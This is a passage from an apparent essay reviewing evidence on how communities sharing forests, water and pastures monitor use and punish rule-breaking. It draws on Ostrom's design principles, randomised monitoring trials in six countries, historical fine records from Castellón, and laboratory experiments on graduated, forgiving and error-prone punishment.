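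The model assumes that firms look years ahead and that inspectors make no mistakes. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested it in a laboratory, compliance differed less sharply between the two groups than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman offered a different explanation for the puzzle. An agency that deals with the same firm in several contexts may tolerate violations in one in exchange for better compliance in another. In that case the leniency is part of a bargain and is weak evidence of the firm's record.

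The best evidence that escalation works at scale comes from air pollution in the United States, where regulators treat repeat offenders as high-priority violators, who face closer scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. Without escalation, it calculates, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if fines stayed at the same level, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage at its current level. These figures come from a model fitted to the plants' behaviour, since the regulators never stopped using escalation.

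### The enforcement pyramid

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned similar ideas into advice for regulators in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base, where most cases should end. Warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties come next, and suspending or revoking the firm's licence is at the top. Regulators start at the bottom, move up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and move down again when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a severe penalty at the top makes persuasion more effective, because firms know they could face that penalty if they keep refusing.

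The pyramid works only under certain conditions, most of which Scholz had already set out in his 1984 article *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. The agency must punish evasion but forgive firms that return to compliance. Firms must care enough about future dealings with the agency to give up a quick gain, and the available penalties must suit the industry. The agency must also be able to tell a firm that won't comply from one that can't, since a heavier penalty won't make a firm comply if it lacks the money or skill to do so.

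The penalty at the top of the pyramid must also be credible. The FAO chapter uses game theory to explain that the threat of expulsion does not deter an offender if the group would be worse off without him, because he knows it will probably forgive him. Users of a crowded commons seldom have this problem, since expelling one user leaves more for the rest. They do have it if they need his labour to maintain the canal or depend on him in other parts of village life. A regulator has the same problem with a factory that employs half a town. Ostracism also weakens when people can easily move away.

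A lenient first penalty can do harm when the offender is calculating. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) showed that when weak deterrence makes harmful misconduct profitable, reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase the harm, because it makes the misconduct more profitable. Ostrom's argument for mercy concerned people who mostly want to keep the rules, so it does not apply to a company that has already counted the fine as a business expense.

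### Yamanaka and Shiwa

Inspectors in the Japanese village of Yamanaka expected the depression to pass and ignored the illegal tree-cutting. When ordinary users break a rule nearly as often as habitual violators do, inspectors can learn almost nothing about a person from one breach, so there was little point in singling anyone out. McKean found that inspectors in another village were also lenient when its leaders were at fault. If the chief opened the mountain too late for people to cut poles for their vegetables, inspectors tended to forgive those who went early.

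Shiwa's farmers could not be lenient about first offenses during their drought. No fine could have replaced a crop once the water was gone, so the men patrolled together to make sure no one could break the rules unseen.

The difference can be expressed as a rule. Suppose the users have caught someone for the first time. They can impose a small penalty and wait to see whether they catch him again, or they can impose a heavy one at once. Let P be the chance that he is a habitual violator, h the harm from each breach and d the detection probability. If he is habitual and a small penalty doesn't change him, he will break the rule another 1/d times, on average, before they catch him again. Waiting therefore costs Ph/d on average. If he is an ordinary user, a heavy penalty costs the group L, which stands for his resentment and the loss of his cooperation. The average cost of punishing heavily at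 once is (1 − P)L. The small penalty is better when

Ph/d < (1 − P)L.

With P at 57 percent, as in the earlier example, leniency is better only when h/d is less than about 0.76L. Let L be 100. If a breach causes 5 units of harm and the users notice half of all breaches, h/d is 10 and leniency is better. If they notice only one breach in 20, h/d is 100, and they should punish heavily at once. If a breach causes 500 units of harm, leniency is wrong even when they notice every breach. Lasting damage increases h, because the group loses something every season until the resource recovers. Leniency therefore suits small, reversible harms that the users are likely to notice.

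The rule does not account for people who plan a first offence because they know the penalty will be small. If all 50 users of a commons did so, the group would suffer 50 breaches before anyone faced a serious penalty, which is another reason to limit leniency to small harms.

Practice elsewhere roughly follows the rule. In Marovo, in the Solomon Islands, people who trespass on fishing grounds usually face reprimands, then public shame and demands for compensation. Fishing with dynamite, which also destroys the reef, may lead to police involvement and heavy court fines. Communities can be lenient even when a resource is scarce. In *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2024) found that irrigation communities in dry southeastern Spain punished water theft flexibly between 1851 and 1948. They interpret this as insurance, in which farmers tolerate some theft by neighbours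 in need and can expect the same leniency when they are in need themselves. A stolen turn of water probably did far less harm than a broken dike at Shiwa.

Flexible punishment also lets the people who administer it show favouritism. In some Uttar Pradesh villages, biased reporting let the dominant castes break forest rules freely. Harijans, members of the lowest castes, resented this and broke the rules as often as they could. Some young Japanese detectives ignored repeated offences in return for sexual favours from girls whose fathers had sent them to cut grass. Leniency supports quasi-voluntary compliance only if the other users can see why the offender deserved it.

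## Does monitoring by users protect the resource?

The commons Ostrom used to derive her design principles are weak evidence that monitoring by users protects the resource, because she picked them for having lasted. She would have left out a village that patrolled its forest carefully and lost it anyway. Researchers have since compared commons in good and bad condition, and some have run trials that introduced monitoring in randomly chosen communities. The comparisons mostly cover home-grown monitoring, which users set up because they wanted it, while the trials cover monitoring that an outside organisation designs, teaches and usually pays for. Home-grown monitoring has the better record, but its effect is much harder to prove.

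### Forests with and without patrols

The best-known comparisons use data from the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, a research network that Ostrom helped to found. Its teams record the condition of forests and the rules of their users in the same way in each country. *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), by Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom, uses these records to compare 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored compliance with their rules tended to have forests that a forester judged to be in better condition, whether or not the group had a formal organisation, depended heavily on the forest or had much social capital (trust and a habit of working together). Other scholars had proposed each of these three factors as the reason some groups succeed, but regular monitoring mattered more than any of them.

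*Forest Commons and Local Enforcement* (2008), by Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal, examined changes in the condition of 152 forests in nine countries. Forests with stronger local enforcement were more likely to be regenerating, after allowing for the size of the forest and of the user group, and for how much people relied on the forest for subsistence and trade. Measuring change matters because a forester's judgement at one time cannot show whether the forest was already in good condition before the patrols began. Regeneration was also more likely in small and medium-sized forests with little commercial value and few people living off them, so some of the successes were in places where people had less reason to break the rules.

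Neither study can show that monitoring caused the difference. Suppose patrols have no effect, but villagers are more likely to patrol when they have something worth guarding, so that 40 of 50 villages with healthy forests patrol and only 10 of 50 with ruined forests do. A researcher who visits all 100 will find 80 percent of the patrolled forests healthy, compared with 20 percent of the unpatrolled ones. Looking at regeneration reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a recovering forest also gives people a reason to start guarding it.

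Strong groups could produce the same pattern. Villagers who trust one another and have a capable leader may patrol more, but they may also replant more and settle quarrels sooner. Gibson and his co-authors allowed for social capital, but this reduces the bias only as far as their measure captured such differences. The bias can also run the other way if villages begin to patrol when illegal loggers arrive, because patrolled forests may then look worse than others even if the patrols are reducing the damage.

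In *Monitoring and Sanctioning in the Commons* (2009), Eric Coleman and Brian Steed used the same programme's data and found that users were more likely to monitor and to punish offenders when they had the right to harvest from the forest. This fits the inspection game, since someone with a right to the wood gains more by catching a thief. But a secure right to harvest also gives people a reason to spare young trees when nobody is watching. Comparing groups that monitor with groups that don't may therefore attribute to monitoring some of the effect of harvesting rights.

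### Conditional cooperators in Ethiopia

Ostrom also claimed that many users keep the rules if others do, and monitor to check that others do. The forest comparisons did not measure these motives. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld measured them in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), which covers 49 groups of forest users in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia.

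Rustagi and his co-authors first had 679 members of forest user groups play a game for real money with an anonymous partner. Each player could keep his money or put some of it into a common fund, which grew and was then split equally between the two. Each player stated in advance how much he would put in for every amount the partner might contribute. The researchers classed players who gave more when the partner gave more as conditional cooperators, and those who gave nothing whatever the partner gave as free riders. They then asked members how much time they spent patrolling. They measured success by the number of young trees per hectare, which shows whether a forest is replacing what people cut.

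Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol than free riders. Rustagi and his co-authors concluded that patrolling was one of the main ways conditional cooperators enforced cooperation.

This comes closer than any other field study to testing the mechanism, because it measured people's motives separately from the state of the forest, using a game unrelated to forests. A healthy forest may well encourage patrols, but it is less obvious why it would change how someone treats a stranger in a single game. It could do so indirectly, because the groups had already managed forests together and members of a successful group may have learned to expect good behaviour from others. The patrol hours were also self-reported, and the study did not separate deterrence from reassurance, since a patrol that deters thieves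 also shows the patroller that the trees are still there.

Members of the Ethiopian groups did the patrolling themselves, but an outside programme had helped to establish the groups and their rights to the forest.

### Trials in six countries

If researchers choose by lottery which communities receive monitoring, a healthy forest or a strong leader cannot be the reason a community has it. Evidence in Governance and Politics, a research network, coordinated trials of this kind in 747 communities across six countries. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues pooled the results in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021).

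| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
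| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

A policy brief by Purohit, with almost the same title, describes what the programmes had in common. Everywhere except China, a partner organisation, usually a non-governmental one, introduced the programme at community workshops. Selected residents then received training, payment and some technology to help them monitor or report, such as water-level sensors in Brazil. They reported on the resource monthly or quarterly for at least a year. Their findings went to the other residents, through fliers or meetings, and to at least one body that managed the resource.

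Slough and her co-authors found that, across the trials, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. The reductions were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on what they called stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. It rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. If introduced monitoring worked mainly by assuring users that others were doing their part, it should have made more of them willing to do theirs, though a year may have been too short for that.

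The sites behind this average also differed widely, including in whether anyone monitored. In five countries, at least 80 percent of the communities assigned to monitoring did some in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell during the year. The partner organisations had a weaker presence there, and the technology did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to monitor if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. This is the second-order problem again, since a community that cannot organise itself to limit its use of water may not be able to organise monitoring either. The analysis compared communities by their assignment in the lottery, whether or not they monitored, so low take-up in Brazil probably made the average effect smaller.

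*Citizen Monitoring of Waterways Decreases Pollution in China by Supporting Government Action and Oversight*, by Mark Buntaine, Bing Zhang and Patrick Hunnicutt (2021), credited the drop in pollution to the state. Residents' reports were useful because officials could act on them. This benefit of monitoring does not depend on users' trust in one another.

### Paid monitors in Peru

The Peruvian trial had the largest apparent effect on forests. Settlers, loggers and coca growers were clearing land that belonged to indigenous communities, often after making private deals with individual members. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) describe the trial in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*. Each community chose three monitors, who received monthly satellite-based alerts showing where to look in territories that averaged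 about 6,500 hectares. The monitors visited the sites, recorded what they found with a smartphone app and reported to the community, which decided whether to confront the intruders or call the authorities.

In the first year, communities with monitors lost an average of 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover than the comparison communities, a reduction of about half. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from 19.4 hectares less loss to 2.6 hectares more, so monitoring may have had no effect. The reduction was concentrated in the half of communities that the researchers had predicted to be at high risk, where it was 22 hectares, again with a wide margin of error. In the second year, the average reduction fell to 3.3 hectares, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

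Before the programme, residents patrolled without pay, and many left the work to others. Once there were paid monitors, residents treated patrolling as the monitors' job and became less willing to take part in collective work on the forest. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen thought the shift to paid monitors may have helped, because trained people with alerts found clearings sooner than volunteers did. The monitors were somewhat like the hired guards of the Spanish huertas. Mutual monitoring probably contributed little to any forest the programme saved, and a community that has stopped patrolling for itself could be worse off when the payments end.

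Payment may also affect who applies for the job. *Monitoring and management of common property resources* (2024), a study of Ethiopian forest user groups, points out that higher wages may attract more capable candidates and discourage corruption, but may also attract people who mainly want the money. These people may do the job badly if nobody can check how hard they work, which is difficult when a monitor walks alone through a large forest.

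### Better governance and no more trees in Liberia

In Liberia, monitoring made village government more open but did not slow deforestation. *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* (Christensen, Hartman and Samii, 2021) covers 120 communities, half of which received monitoring. Chiefs nominated four monitors each. A local organisation trained the monitors and accompanied them on three patrols at least three months apart. It also checked that they presented their findings at a public meeting after each patrol. The programme cost about $1,200 per community for the year.

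Before monitoring began, ordinary villagers had little role in managing the forest, and only 5 percent of households in the comparison communities reported taking part. In communities with monitors, households knew more about how people used the forest, had more influence over the rules and were more willing to enforce them. They also reported receiving more of the benefits when outsiders came to log, and chiefs reported being watched more closely. Neither satellite images nor independent patrols showed any fall in forest use.

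Christensen and his co-authors gave two reasons. First, households were not competing with one another for the forest in the way Ostrom's theory assumes. Only about a quarter of households in the comparison communities had recently used it for private economic activity, and only 4 percent had seen a conflict between households over it in the previous year. Most of the important decisions were deals between chiefs and outside loggers. Second, giving households a say did not produce a majority for cutting less. Although 95 percent said protecting the environment was important even at the expense of income and jobs, roughly 30 percent wanted more small-scale logging, farms or commercial concessions in the forest.

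Monitoring helps users enforce rules they want. In Ostrom's villages those rules limited use, because the users expected to gain from the limits. The Liberian villagers had no such expectation, so the trial provides little evidence on whether monitoring can sustain an agreement that users have already made. It is better evidence against the idea that monitoring will lead users to make one. Christensen and colleagues recommended paying villagers to leave the forest standing and using monitors to ensure the payments reached people beyond the chief's friends.

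### Displacement in Uganda

People who expect to be seen in one part of a forest can cut in another. The Ugandan trial was one of the few designed to look for this. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons*, studied 110 villages that already had most of Ostrom's design principles, fully or in part, including clear boundaries, graduated penalties and procedures for settling disputes. In three out of four villages somebody checked the forest at least once a week, but this was mostly outsiders, and villagers volunteered to monitor in only 8 percent of villages. To add monitoring by residents, the trial paid six people in each village with the programme to record cutting, grazing and charcoal-making along paths into the forest every month for a year. They displayed the results on a poster and led a discussion of them at a village meeting.

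On a combined index of forest use, the villages with monitors did no better than the comparison villages. Satellite images showed about half as much forest loss around the monitored paths as in the comparison villages, a saving of roughly 450 square metres per village, though this result weakens under a stricter statistical test. In the less closely watched forest nearby, including forest beside neighbouring villages outside the study, the villages with monitors had an estimated 12,600 square metres of extra loss, 28 times the saving.

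Displacement alone would not produce an increase that large, because people who have to carry wood farther should take less of it. The increase is much smaller without two villages whose neighbours lost an extreme amount of forest. The neighbours may also have cut more themselves, since the effect was greater where they had no institutions for managing their forest. When Eisenbarth and colleagues left out the two extreme cases and also counted wooded land around people's houses, the overall effect was close to zero. The trial is therefore better evidence that monitoring moved cutting elsewhere than that it increased the total.

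The displacement of cutting is a clue to people's motives. A villager who holds back because she trusts others to do the same has no new reason to cut in the next village's forest, but one who fears a penalty does. Eisenbarth and colleagues found almost no change in norms, as people in villages with monitors were only 2 percentage points less likely to think it acceptable to break the rules. Villagers who attended the meetings thought penalties more likely than those who didn't, but they may have thought so before attending. The study tentatively concluded that fear of sanctions caused at least part of the displacement. If so, the programme produced some deterrence but little quasi-voluntary compliance. The researchers suggested monitoring more of the forest, or making it harder to predict which parts would go unmonitored.

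Displacement also weakens the earlier comparisons of forests. If patrols drive woodcutters into a neighbour's unpatrolled forest, the patrolled forest improves and the other deteriorates, so comparing the two will overstate what the patrols achieved. The Ugandan trial detected displacement only because it measured forest that nobody had asked the monitors to protect.

### What the trials leave open

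The trials are the stronger evidence on cause and effect, but they cannot measure the effect of monitoring that villages set up themselves. Villages that valued monitoring had often set it up already, so a trial that introduces it mostly reaches villages that had not wanted it enough to organise it, or had not managed to. Monitoring could have a small average effect in those villages and still have a large effect in the ones Ostrom studied. Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues similarly note in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* that desirable institutions usually arise from within a community, which makes their effects hard to isolate.

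Introduced monitoring also differs from monitoring that users set up themselves. The Liberian monitors patrolled three times in a year and the Ugandan ones once a month, while a farmer in a rotation is at the canal whenever her turn comes. Both programmes probably did more to inform people about the forest than to catch anyone. In Uganda, the National Forest Authority still imposed most formal penalties, and the official rules did not change during the trial, whereas Ostrom's users could change a rule that was hard to monitor.

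The trials were also short, and trust may take longer than a year to build. Coppock, Karlan and colleagues, in *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance*, ran a randomised evaluation of a longer programme, which supported communities in managing shared pastures and cattle for four years. The communities governed their pastures better, but neither the land nor household incomes improved. The programme covered rangeland management as a whole, so the evaluation cannot show the effect of monitoring alone. The review of 60 land-management programmes by 3ie (2025), an organisation that evaluates development projects, has the same limitation because it groups community monitoring with the transfer of responsibility from central to local bodies.

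Outsiders may do more good by monitoring local leaders. Kahsay and colleagues added outside monitoring to a community forestry programme in Ethiopia to make local leaders more accountable. They compared monitoring from below with monitoring from above, and their evidence favoured government monitoring. Under Ostrom's fourth principle, monitors answer to users, but users who depend on a leader may struggle to hold that leader to account without outside help.

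## Do graduated penalties work better than fixed or heavy ones?

The monitoring trials changed who watched the resource but left the penalties mostly as they were, so the evidence on penalties has to come from old account books, village studies and laboratory experiments. Most of it tests small first fines, escalation and forgiveness together, because a graduated scale combines all three. A group could adopt any of these without the others. It could keep fines small even for repeat offenders, or impose heavy fines but soon disregard past offenses. A village that prospers under graduated penalties may therefore owe its success to only one of the three.

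### Fines of a few pennies

The most detailed field record comes from Castellón, an irrigated plain north of Valencia. The historian Thomas Glick studied its records of fines for 1443, when officials imposed 441, and 1486, when they imposed 499. Ostrom used his figures. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42 percent of the cases concerned attempts to get water illegally, and the others concerned harm such as flooding a road or wasting water.

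The rules authorised high fines, but the officials charged a few pennies at most. They set the amount according to the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, for a total of 25,000. The books list about 200 thefts, or 0.8 percent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only 3.2 percent.

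Fines of a few pennies cannot have deterred many thieves on their own. In a dry spell a stolen turn could be worth far more, so a farmer who was sure the guards would catch him could still come out ahead. The reward cannot explain why farmers reported one another either, since the accuser received a third of a very small sum. They probably reported thefts to protect their own water. Reports from guards and farmers led to more than one fine a day, so everyone knew that someone was watching, and Ostrom thought that a farmer who was caught also suffered some humiliation.

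Small fines were therefore compatible with high compliance in Castellón. It is unknown whether they worked better than heavy fines would have, because there is no similar community with heavy fines for comparison. The repeat offenders give some reason for doubt. Two-thirds of the offenders in a year's book appear in it only once. Of the remaining third, 41 percent appear twice and 12 percent more than five times, so repeat offenders account for at least three-fifths of the cases. One quarrelsome man faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486, and a few pennies evidently did not stop people like him. Castellón is good evidence that small fines can work, but it provides very little evidence about escalation, because Glick did not include an offender's record among the reasons fines varied.

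The zanjeras, irrigation societies in the Philippines, fined members who missed their labour days. Members turned up for about 94 percent of these days, even though the work could be dangerous because teams had to pound poles into a fast river to rebuild a dam that floods destroyed every year. Members paid their fines in full in five of the nine societies, and only one society had serious trouble collecting them. Full payment suggests that members accepted the fines as fair, but it doesn't show that the fines brought them to work, because a member who kept staying away could also lose his land.

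### Written rules that seldom escalate

If graduated penalties were essential to a lasting commons, they should appear often in the written rules of commons that lasted. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) counted graduated sanctions in the rules of 24 long-lived European commons, some with records spanning more than 600 years. They also counted what they called differentiated sanctions, which varied the penalty for the same offence according to the circumstances, such as whether it happened at night, or the offender's position.

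| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules with a sanction attached | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

Graduated sanctions existed but were rare. In 1806, for example, the Dutch commons of Raalterwoold charged 2 gulden for a first offence of collecting manure, 6 for a second and 12 for every one after that. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no written penalty. De Moor and colleagues suggest that users who wrote their own rules, as the Dutch and Spanish did, understood the reasons for them and needed fewer threats. English commoners had less control because manor courts set and enforced the rules. But the comparison covers only three countries, so any other difference between England and the continent could explain the pattern equally well.

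These figures weaken the claim that escalation is necessary, since these commons lasted for generations with little escalation in their written rules. They are weaker evidence against Ostrom's principle as she worded it, which also lets sanctions vary with the context of an offence, as some of the differentiated Spanish ones did. Written rules may also be a poor guide to practice. Castellón's ordinances prescribed heavy penalties, but officials charged pennies.

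De Moor and colleagues also concluded that the Dutch used graduation mainly against immediate threats to the commons. Their example is Coevorden, the commons with the most graduated sanctions, where 25 of the 99 concerned branding horses, burying dead animals, and maintaining fences and ditches. A quarter of the sanctions is weak evidence that this was the main use. These are also duties that an offender can still perform after the first fine. An owner who had not branded his animals paid one daalder, then another if he failed to have it done within eight days, and then lost the animals. A rising penalty of this kind sets deadlines that press the offender to do the job, which is a different purpose from identifying habitual violators.

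### Heavy fines, gossip and favouritism

Present-day villages have used both much heavier and much lighter penalties than Castellón. The FAO chapter, by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau, compares several. Teelin Bay in Ireland, where salmon fishermen take turns at the best spots, is among the lightest. Nobody there has the authority to reprimand a man who jumps his turn, let alone fine him. People gossip about him in the pub and at home, and violations are rare and slight. Everyone can see who is fishing where, and this probably does more to prevent violations than the mildness of the punishment.

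Kottapalle, the southern Indian village that charged about a day's wage for an animal caught at night, by contrast protected its crops and water with first penalties that were not small. Its council paid field guards less than a labourer earned, and they made up the difference by keeping the small fines and a share of the larger ones. This gave them a strong motive to fine people, perhaps too strong. But the council met in public and decided the larger cases itself, so guards who abused the arrangement would have had to defend their conduct before the village. A farmer who didn't pay the men who distributed the water risked having them cut off his supply the next year until his crop suffered.

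Political scientist Shui Yan Tang's survey of irrigation systems, mostly in Asia, suggests that actually imposing penalties matters more than how heavy they are. Users routinely followed the rules in 13 of the 14 farmer-owned systems with guards, but in only 5 of the 11 without them and 7 of the 11 government-owned systems with guards. Tang found that the farmers' guards were more likely than the government's to punish violators. He did not control for the size of the systems, which may explain some of the difference.

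Agrawal's study of six forest villages in Uttar Pradesh is less encouraging about penalties of any kind. Village councils could demand an apology, confiscate a scythe, impose a fine, withdraw a villager's rights or go to court, and they considered whether the offender was a known troublemaker. Villagers still routinely entered the forests illegally, even where councils spent heavily on guards. Forests did better where enforcement was stronger, and many offenders paid their fines and promised to behave where councils applied penalties impartially. Graduated penalties would not have helped in villages where biased reporting protected the dominant castes, because those offenders did not receive even the mildest penalty.

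### Escalation in the laboratory

Villages that differ in their penalties also differ in much else, so only an experiment can compare the penalties themselves. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports the most direct test so far, a laboratory game in which participants drew on a shared resource and could punish one another. The experiment compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, which here rose with the offender's record. It also compared groups that were assigned a type of sanction with groups that chose their own.

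In the laboratory, graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. The delay makes sense if graduated sanctions work by exposing habitual offenders, which takes time. But the long term here is only the later part of a game, a much weaker test than a Dutch commons that lasted three centuries. Graduated sanctions also usually start lower than strict ones, in addition to rising with repeat offenses, so lighter punishment of first offenders may explain part of the advantage.

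Van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, found a stronger effect with 40 groups that harvested from a shared pool. Some groups voted on their conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them, and some groups of each kind could fine violators. Groups that voted and could fine cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the experimenters removed the fines. Groups that could fine but had their rules imposed cooperated least, so the power to fine seems to have reduced their cooperation. If so, the effect of a penalty of any size depends on who made the rule.

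In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran 2014), participants voted on whether to have a formal scheme of fines or to punish one another informally. Formal schemes that the participants designed themselves were popular and efficient as long as they had no up-front cost. Real irrigation communities do face such a cost, because they have to pay guards before they can fine anyone.

### Punishing when the record is wrong

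Players in laboratory experiments usually see exactly what the others did, but a farmer with a dry field may blame the wrong neighbour. Two experiments introduced such errors, and their results support different parts of Ostrom's account.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reversed a player's intended move. Such errors are very damaging to strict reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the partner's last move. If an accident turns one cooperative move into a defection, the partner retaliates, the first player retaliates for that, and they alternate punishments until another accident breaks the pattern. In the long run they cooperate only half the time, however rare the accidents are. If each waits for two defections in a row before retaliating, a single accident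 leads to only one bad round.

The players behaved much as this reasoning suggests. In some versions of the game, a player who expected his partner to cooperate had good reason to do the same, which made cooperation an equilibrium. In those versions, the strategies that earned the most were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. But leniency earns well only while few people exploit it, because a player who knows that his partner always overlooks a single defection can defect every other round and escape punishment. The finding is also limited because the players had no way to fine each other.

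Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. The entry counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. That standard works better for a single effect than for a ranking of strategies, so the replication supports the experiment in general more than it supports leniency in particular.

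In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), the economists Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner varied how much damage a punishment could do. Over many rounds, group members decided whether to contribute to a shared fund and could pay to punish one another. When everyone saw contributions accurately, stronger punishment always raised average earnings, even after subtracting what punishers and punished lost, which favours heavy penalties. In other groups, a contributor had a 10 percent chance of being recorded as a free rider. There, punishment of standard strength left people worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment increased cooperation only enough to cover its cost, so earnings were about the same as without punishment.

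People who contribute can still be punished when the record is unreliable. If ten people all contribute and each has a 10 percent chance of a false entry, at least one will be recorded as a free rider in about 65 percent of rounds. Each false entry may lead to a punishment that deters nobody.

The middling punishment did worst in this experiment, but that counts only partly against small fines in a commons. In the laboratory, punishment destroyed money on both sides, whereas a fine in Castellón transferred pennies from the offender to an official and the accuser. Fines there wasted less, so a mistaken one mainly lost the goodwill of the person who paid it. Irrigators, unlike the players, can also ask the accused what happened. A group that hears a case before it punishes will make fewer errors than one whose members act on a list.

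Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, tested something close to such a hearing. Groups cooperated more and earned more when a majority had to approve each punishment than when individuals punished on their own, whether or not the records of contributions were accurate. Most of the improvement came from reducing punishment of people who had contributed. The water court of Valencia, where elected officials question the parties in public each Thursday, similarly makes it harder for a farmer with a grudge to get someone punished who has followed the rules.

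### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where Gneezy and Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late. After a few weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

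Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations, and whether graduated penalties avoid the problem depends on which is right. Parents may have been unsure what the centre would do to someone who was often late, until the fine showed them that the worst was 10 shekels. Escalating fines would solve this. Alternatively, parents who had felt that they were imposing on a teacher may have come to feel that they were buying her time. Escalating fines would not help then, because parents would still be paying for her time, but apologies like those Japanese villages demanded might.

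The field records support the reply but don't prove it. If Castellón's farmers had treated a fine of a few pennies as the price of water, they would have taken it far more than 200 times in 25,000 chances. The few men whom the guards caught repeatedly may have seen it that way. The zanjera fines are the closest parallel to the day-care fine, because both charge people for failing to turn up. A member who disliked hauling rock could have paid to stay at home, but few did. The threat of losing land in the Philippines and the neighbours' contempt in Spain could also explain these results. Teelin Bay shows that contempt can be enough without a fine.

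Apologies can lose their deterrent effect too. The forest councils of Uttar Pradesh often excused repeat offenders who apologised, and illegal cutting remained routine. If a villager can apologise every month and go on cutting, he is in effect accepting some embarrassment in exchange for the wood.

The day-care fine also differed from a commons fine in that the centres imposed it and the parents had no part in setting it, a difference the usual reply leaves out. In the experiment by DeCaro and colleagues, enforcement did worst in this situation. Some of the apparent price effect may therefore be resentment of a rule that somebody else made. To separate the two, a study would need a day-care centre where the parents had voted for the fine.

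### Size, escalation and forgiveness

Forgiveness has the best support of the three features. In a controlled experiment that varied little else, when moves sometimes went wrong, players who overlooked a first defection and later returned to cooperation earned more. The experiment involved pairs, though, and the result may not hold in a village of hundreds, where more people could exploit a tolerant rule.

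One direct test, by van Klingeren and Buskens, supports escalating penalties, but a set of centuries-old commons mostly managed without writing them into their rules. Escalation is probably useful but probably not necessary. It should matter most where a minority offends repeatedly, as at Castellón, and where users can remember who the offenders are.

The evidence does not show how large penalties should be in general. Fines of pennies were enough in Castellón, while Kottapalle charged a day's wage or more. In the laboratory, heavier punishment left groups better off when records were accurate, but its benefits only matched its costs when they were not. How much a group can gain from punishing harder seems to depend on how reliable its records are, so a group that often accuses the wrong person should improve its hearings before it raises its fines.

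## What happens when violations cannot be observed cheaply?

A penalty deters someone only if the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a breach is worth 100. If users notice half of all breaches, a penalty of just over 200 is enough. If they notice 2 percent, the penalty must exceed 5,000, and a fine of 200 would cost the offender an average of only 4 per breach. Raising the fine with each offence helps little, because the offender will commit about 50 breaches before the first fine and another 50 before the second. Lenient penalties are better suited to violations that users are likely to notice.

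The group could fine people 5,000 from the start, but some of them will be innocent. Suppose the users wrongly accuse 1 percent of honest users each season. With a penalty of 200, an honest user loses 2 a season on average. With a penalty of 5,000, she loses 50, half of what a thief gains from a breach.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed. Someone deciding whether to break a rule compares what he can expect to lose as a violator with what he can expect to lose anyway. If d is the detection probability, f the chance of a false alarm, S the penalty and g the gain, he keeps the rule only if

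(d − f)S > g.

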